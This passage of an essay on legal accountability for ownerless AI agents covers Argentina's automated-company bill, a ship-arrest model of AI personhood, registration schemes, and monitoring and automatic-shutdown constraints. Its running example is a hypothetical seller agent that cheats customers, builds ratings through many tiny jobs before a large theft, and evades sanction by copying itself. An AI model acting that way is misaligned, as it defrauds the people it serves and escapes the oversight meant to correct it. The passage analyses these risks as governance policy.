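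Another critic, the lawyer Pablo Serdán, argues in El Destape's *Empresas sin empleados, dueños invisibles y justicia offshore* that the bill cuts the chain of responsibility, so that the people behind an automated company keep its profits while the technology is held responsible for the harm. The same article reports that the entrepreneur Emiliano Kargieman had proposed an emergency off switch, which the government left out. According to Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026), the government defended the bill by saying that an automated company is a kind of ordinary stock corporation, with all the usual duties.

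Reports differ on how much the original text required of humans. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) described human shareholders as optional but said a person still had to answer for the company's debts. El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* reported that Article 14 limited liability to the company's own assets, and that this worried senators whose votes the government needed.

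The government gave way in August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that every automated company would need a responsible party. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* quotes her as wanting at least one "legal person" on the governing body with the competence to control automated systems. A legal person can be another company, so under this wording a victim could find that the responsible party is just another empty shell company. El Cronista reported that the new text would require identifiable humans, which would close that gap. At the start of October the bill was still before the Senate and its text could change.

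The bill would also do little about agents without a principal. The head of Argentina's companies regulator told senators that it covers only DAOs that identify all their members and beneficial owners, and that it would not apply to the anonymous ones operating today.

### Arresting an agent like a ship

Leibo and colleagues start from AI agents that have no owner. They describe personhood as an addressable bundle of obligations. The bundle contains whatever duties and rights a society finds it useful to attach to an entity, so it can vary from case to case. An AI could have a duty to pay for damage but no right to vote. "Addressable" means that others can identify the entity, communicate with it and sanction it, even when no human is responsible for it.

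Their model is maritime law. A shipowner may be abroad or hide behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship and hear a case against the ship itself, without assuming that the ship is conscious. If the owner doesn't come forward and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victim.

For the seller agent, the court would need something similar to hold on to:

- Money. Roman slave owners could give a slave a separate fund to trade with, and the owner's liability ended where the fund did. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium" on this model, in the form of registered capital or insurance that covers the agent's damages.
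- The registration. If agents need a registered title to do business, a court can take the title away. Other registered agents would have to refuse service to the seller or risk a sanction themselves.
- The software. A court could order its "arrest", but this is much weaker than arresting a ship, because another copy may be running somewhere else.

Copying is the main weakness of the comparison. Leibo and colleagues want registries to record which agent created which, and to put new agents from a sanctioned operator on probation or refuse them. They also sketch an alternative in which an agent exists legally only through its relationships. If the seller cheated, its supervising agent would face extra monitoring, and agents the seller created later would start under suspicion. This would make a fresh start harder, but would also punish agents that did nothing wrong, and their owners.

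Arresting a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back. If no owner appears, the arrest still pays the victim and takes the ship out of service. Arresting the seller's money and title would do the same. An agent with no principal could then be sanctioned in the sense of being incapacitated, and the customer would be paid, whether or not the agent responds to incentives. The addressable bundle therefore requires neither an owner nor an AI that responds to incentives, unlike the A-corp, which requires human owners and aims to influence the AIs that manage it.

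Shruti Rajagopalan thinks legal personality would help less than its supporters suppose. According to the abstract of her 2026 paper in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could question and replace. She finds that when an agent has no identifiable developer or deployer, five liability doctrines all fail because there is nobody to hold responsible. Personhood alone would not supply a representative, assets or a way to stop the agent. She would require registration, identification, verification, proof of ability to pay, traceability over the agent's life and a means of suspension, so that a human is again answerable for the agent.

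Leibo and colleagues would also add most of those things to personhood, so the proposals differ less in practice than the dispute over the word "personhood" suggests. They do differ in how they would treat an agent for which no human can be found. Rajagopalan's scheme would suspend it, whereas Leibo and colleagues could let it keep trading if it has enough money to pay for the damage it might do.

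### Constraints in advance

Hu and colleagues instead propose three constraints to make reputation unnecessary: binding the agent's identity to its configuration, continuously monitoring its actions against a specification it has declared, and automatically restricting or stopping it when it deviates. For example, the seller might declare that it delivers each file within a day. If an order became overdue, the platform would immediately block new prepayments, before anyone had written a review.

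The case for constraints is strong where reputation works least well. A constraint applies from the first offence, so it protects the first victim. It doesn't depend on the agent fearing anything or the owner being alive. It also acts as fast as the agent, which could otherwise earn a good rating in hours through thousands of tiny jobs and then use it to commit one large theft. For some harms, such as a leaked address list, no later sanction can restore what the customer lost.

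But somebody has to describe the misconduct beforehand. It is easy to check whether a file arrived within a day, but harder to check whether it still has too many duplicates, and nobody can write a rule against a trick that no agent has tried yet. Reviews can reveal problems the designers of the rules didn't think of.

Constraints also cost money on every order, including the honest ones. Suppose a person checks each file before the seller gets paid, at 5 dollars a check. Missing files cost customers an average of 4.37 dollars per order, so refunding the victims is cheaper than checking every file. But if one order in a thousand leads to a leak that does 100,000 dollars of damage, the expected loss is 100 dollars per order. A 5-dollar check that prevents even a tenth of the leaks then avoids an expected 10 dollars of damage per order.

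Hu and colleagues defend continuous monitoring on the grounds that agents have no privacy interests and that the monitor checks compliance, not the content of people's dealings. But it is hard to check compliance without seeing that content. To check whether the seller has cleaned an address list, for example, the monitor has to read the addresses. Flanagan's worry about linking people's requests applies to monitors as much as to identifiers.

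Someone must also install and maintain the constraints. Hu and colleagues direct them at operators and protocols, but an operator that profits from not delivering files won't adopt them voluntarily. It will adopt them if customers avoid sellers without them, if a court can make it pay, or if the marketplace threatens to close its account, all of which are sanctions. Hu and colleagues present their proposal as a change of outlook rather than a finished design. They note that insurers don't yet have the data to price such risks and that nobody has studied how the three mechanisms would work together.

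For prepaid data cleaning, it would be sensible to use escrow to protect against missing files and ratings to judge the quality of the work. A badly cleaned file would still get a low rating only if someone at the company read it.
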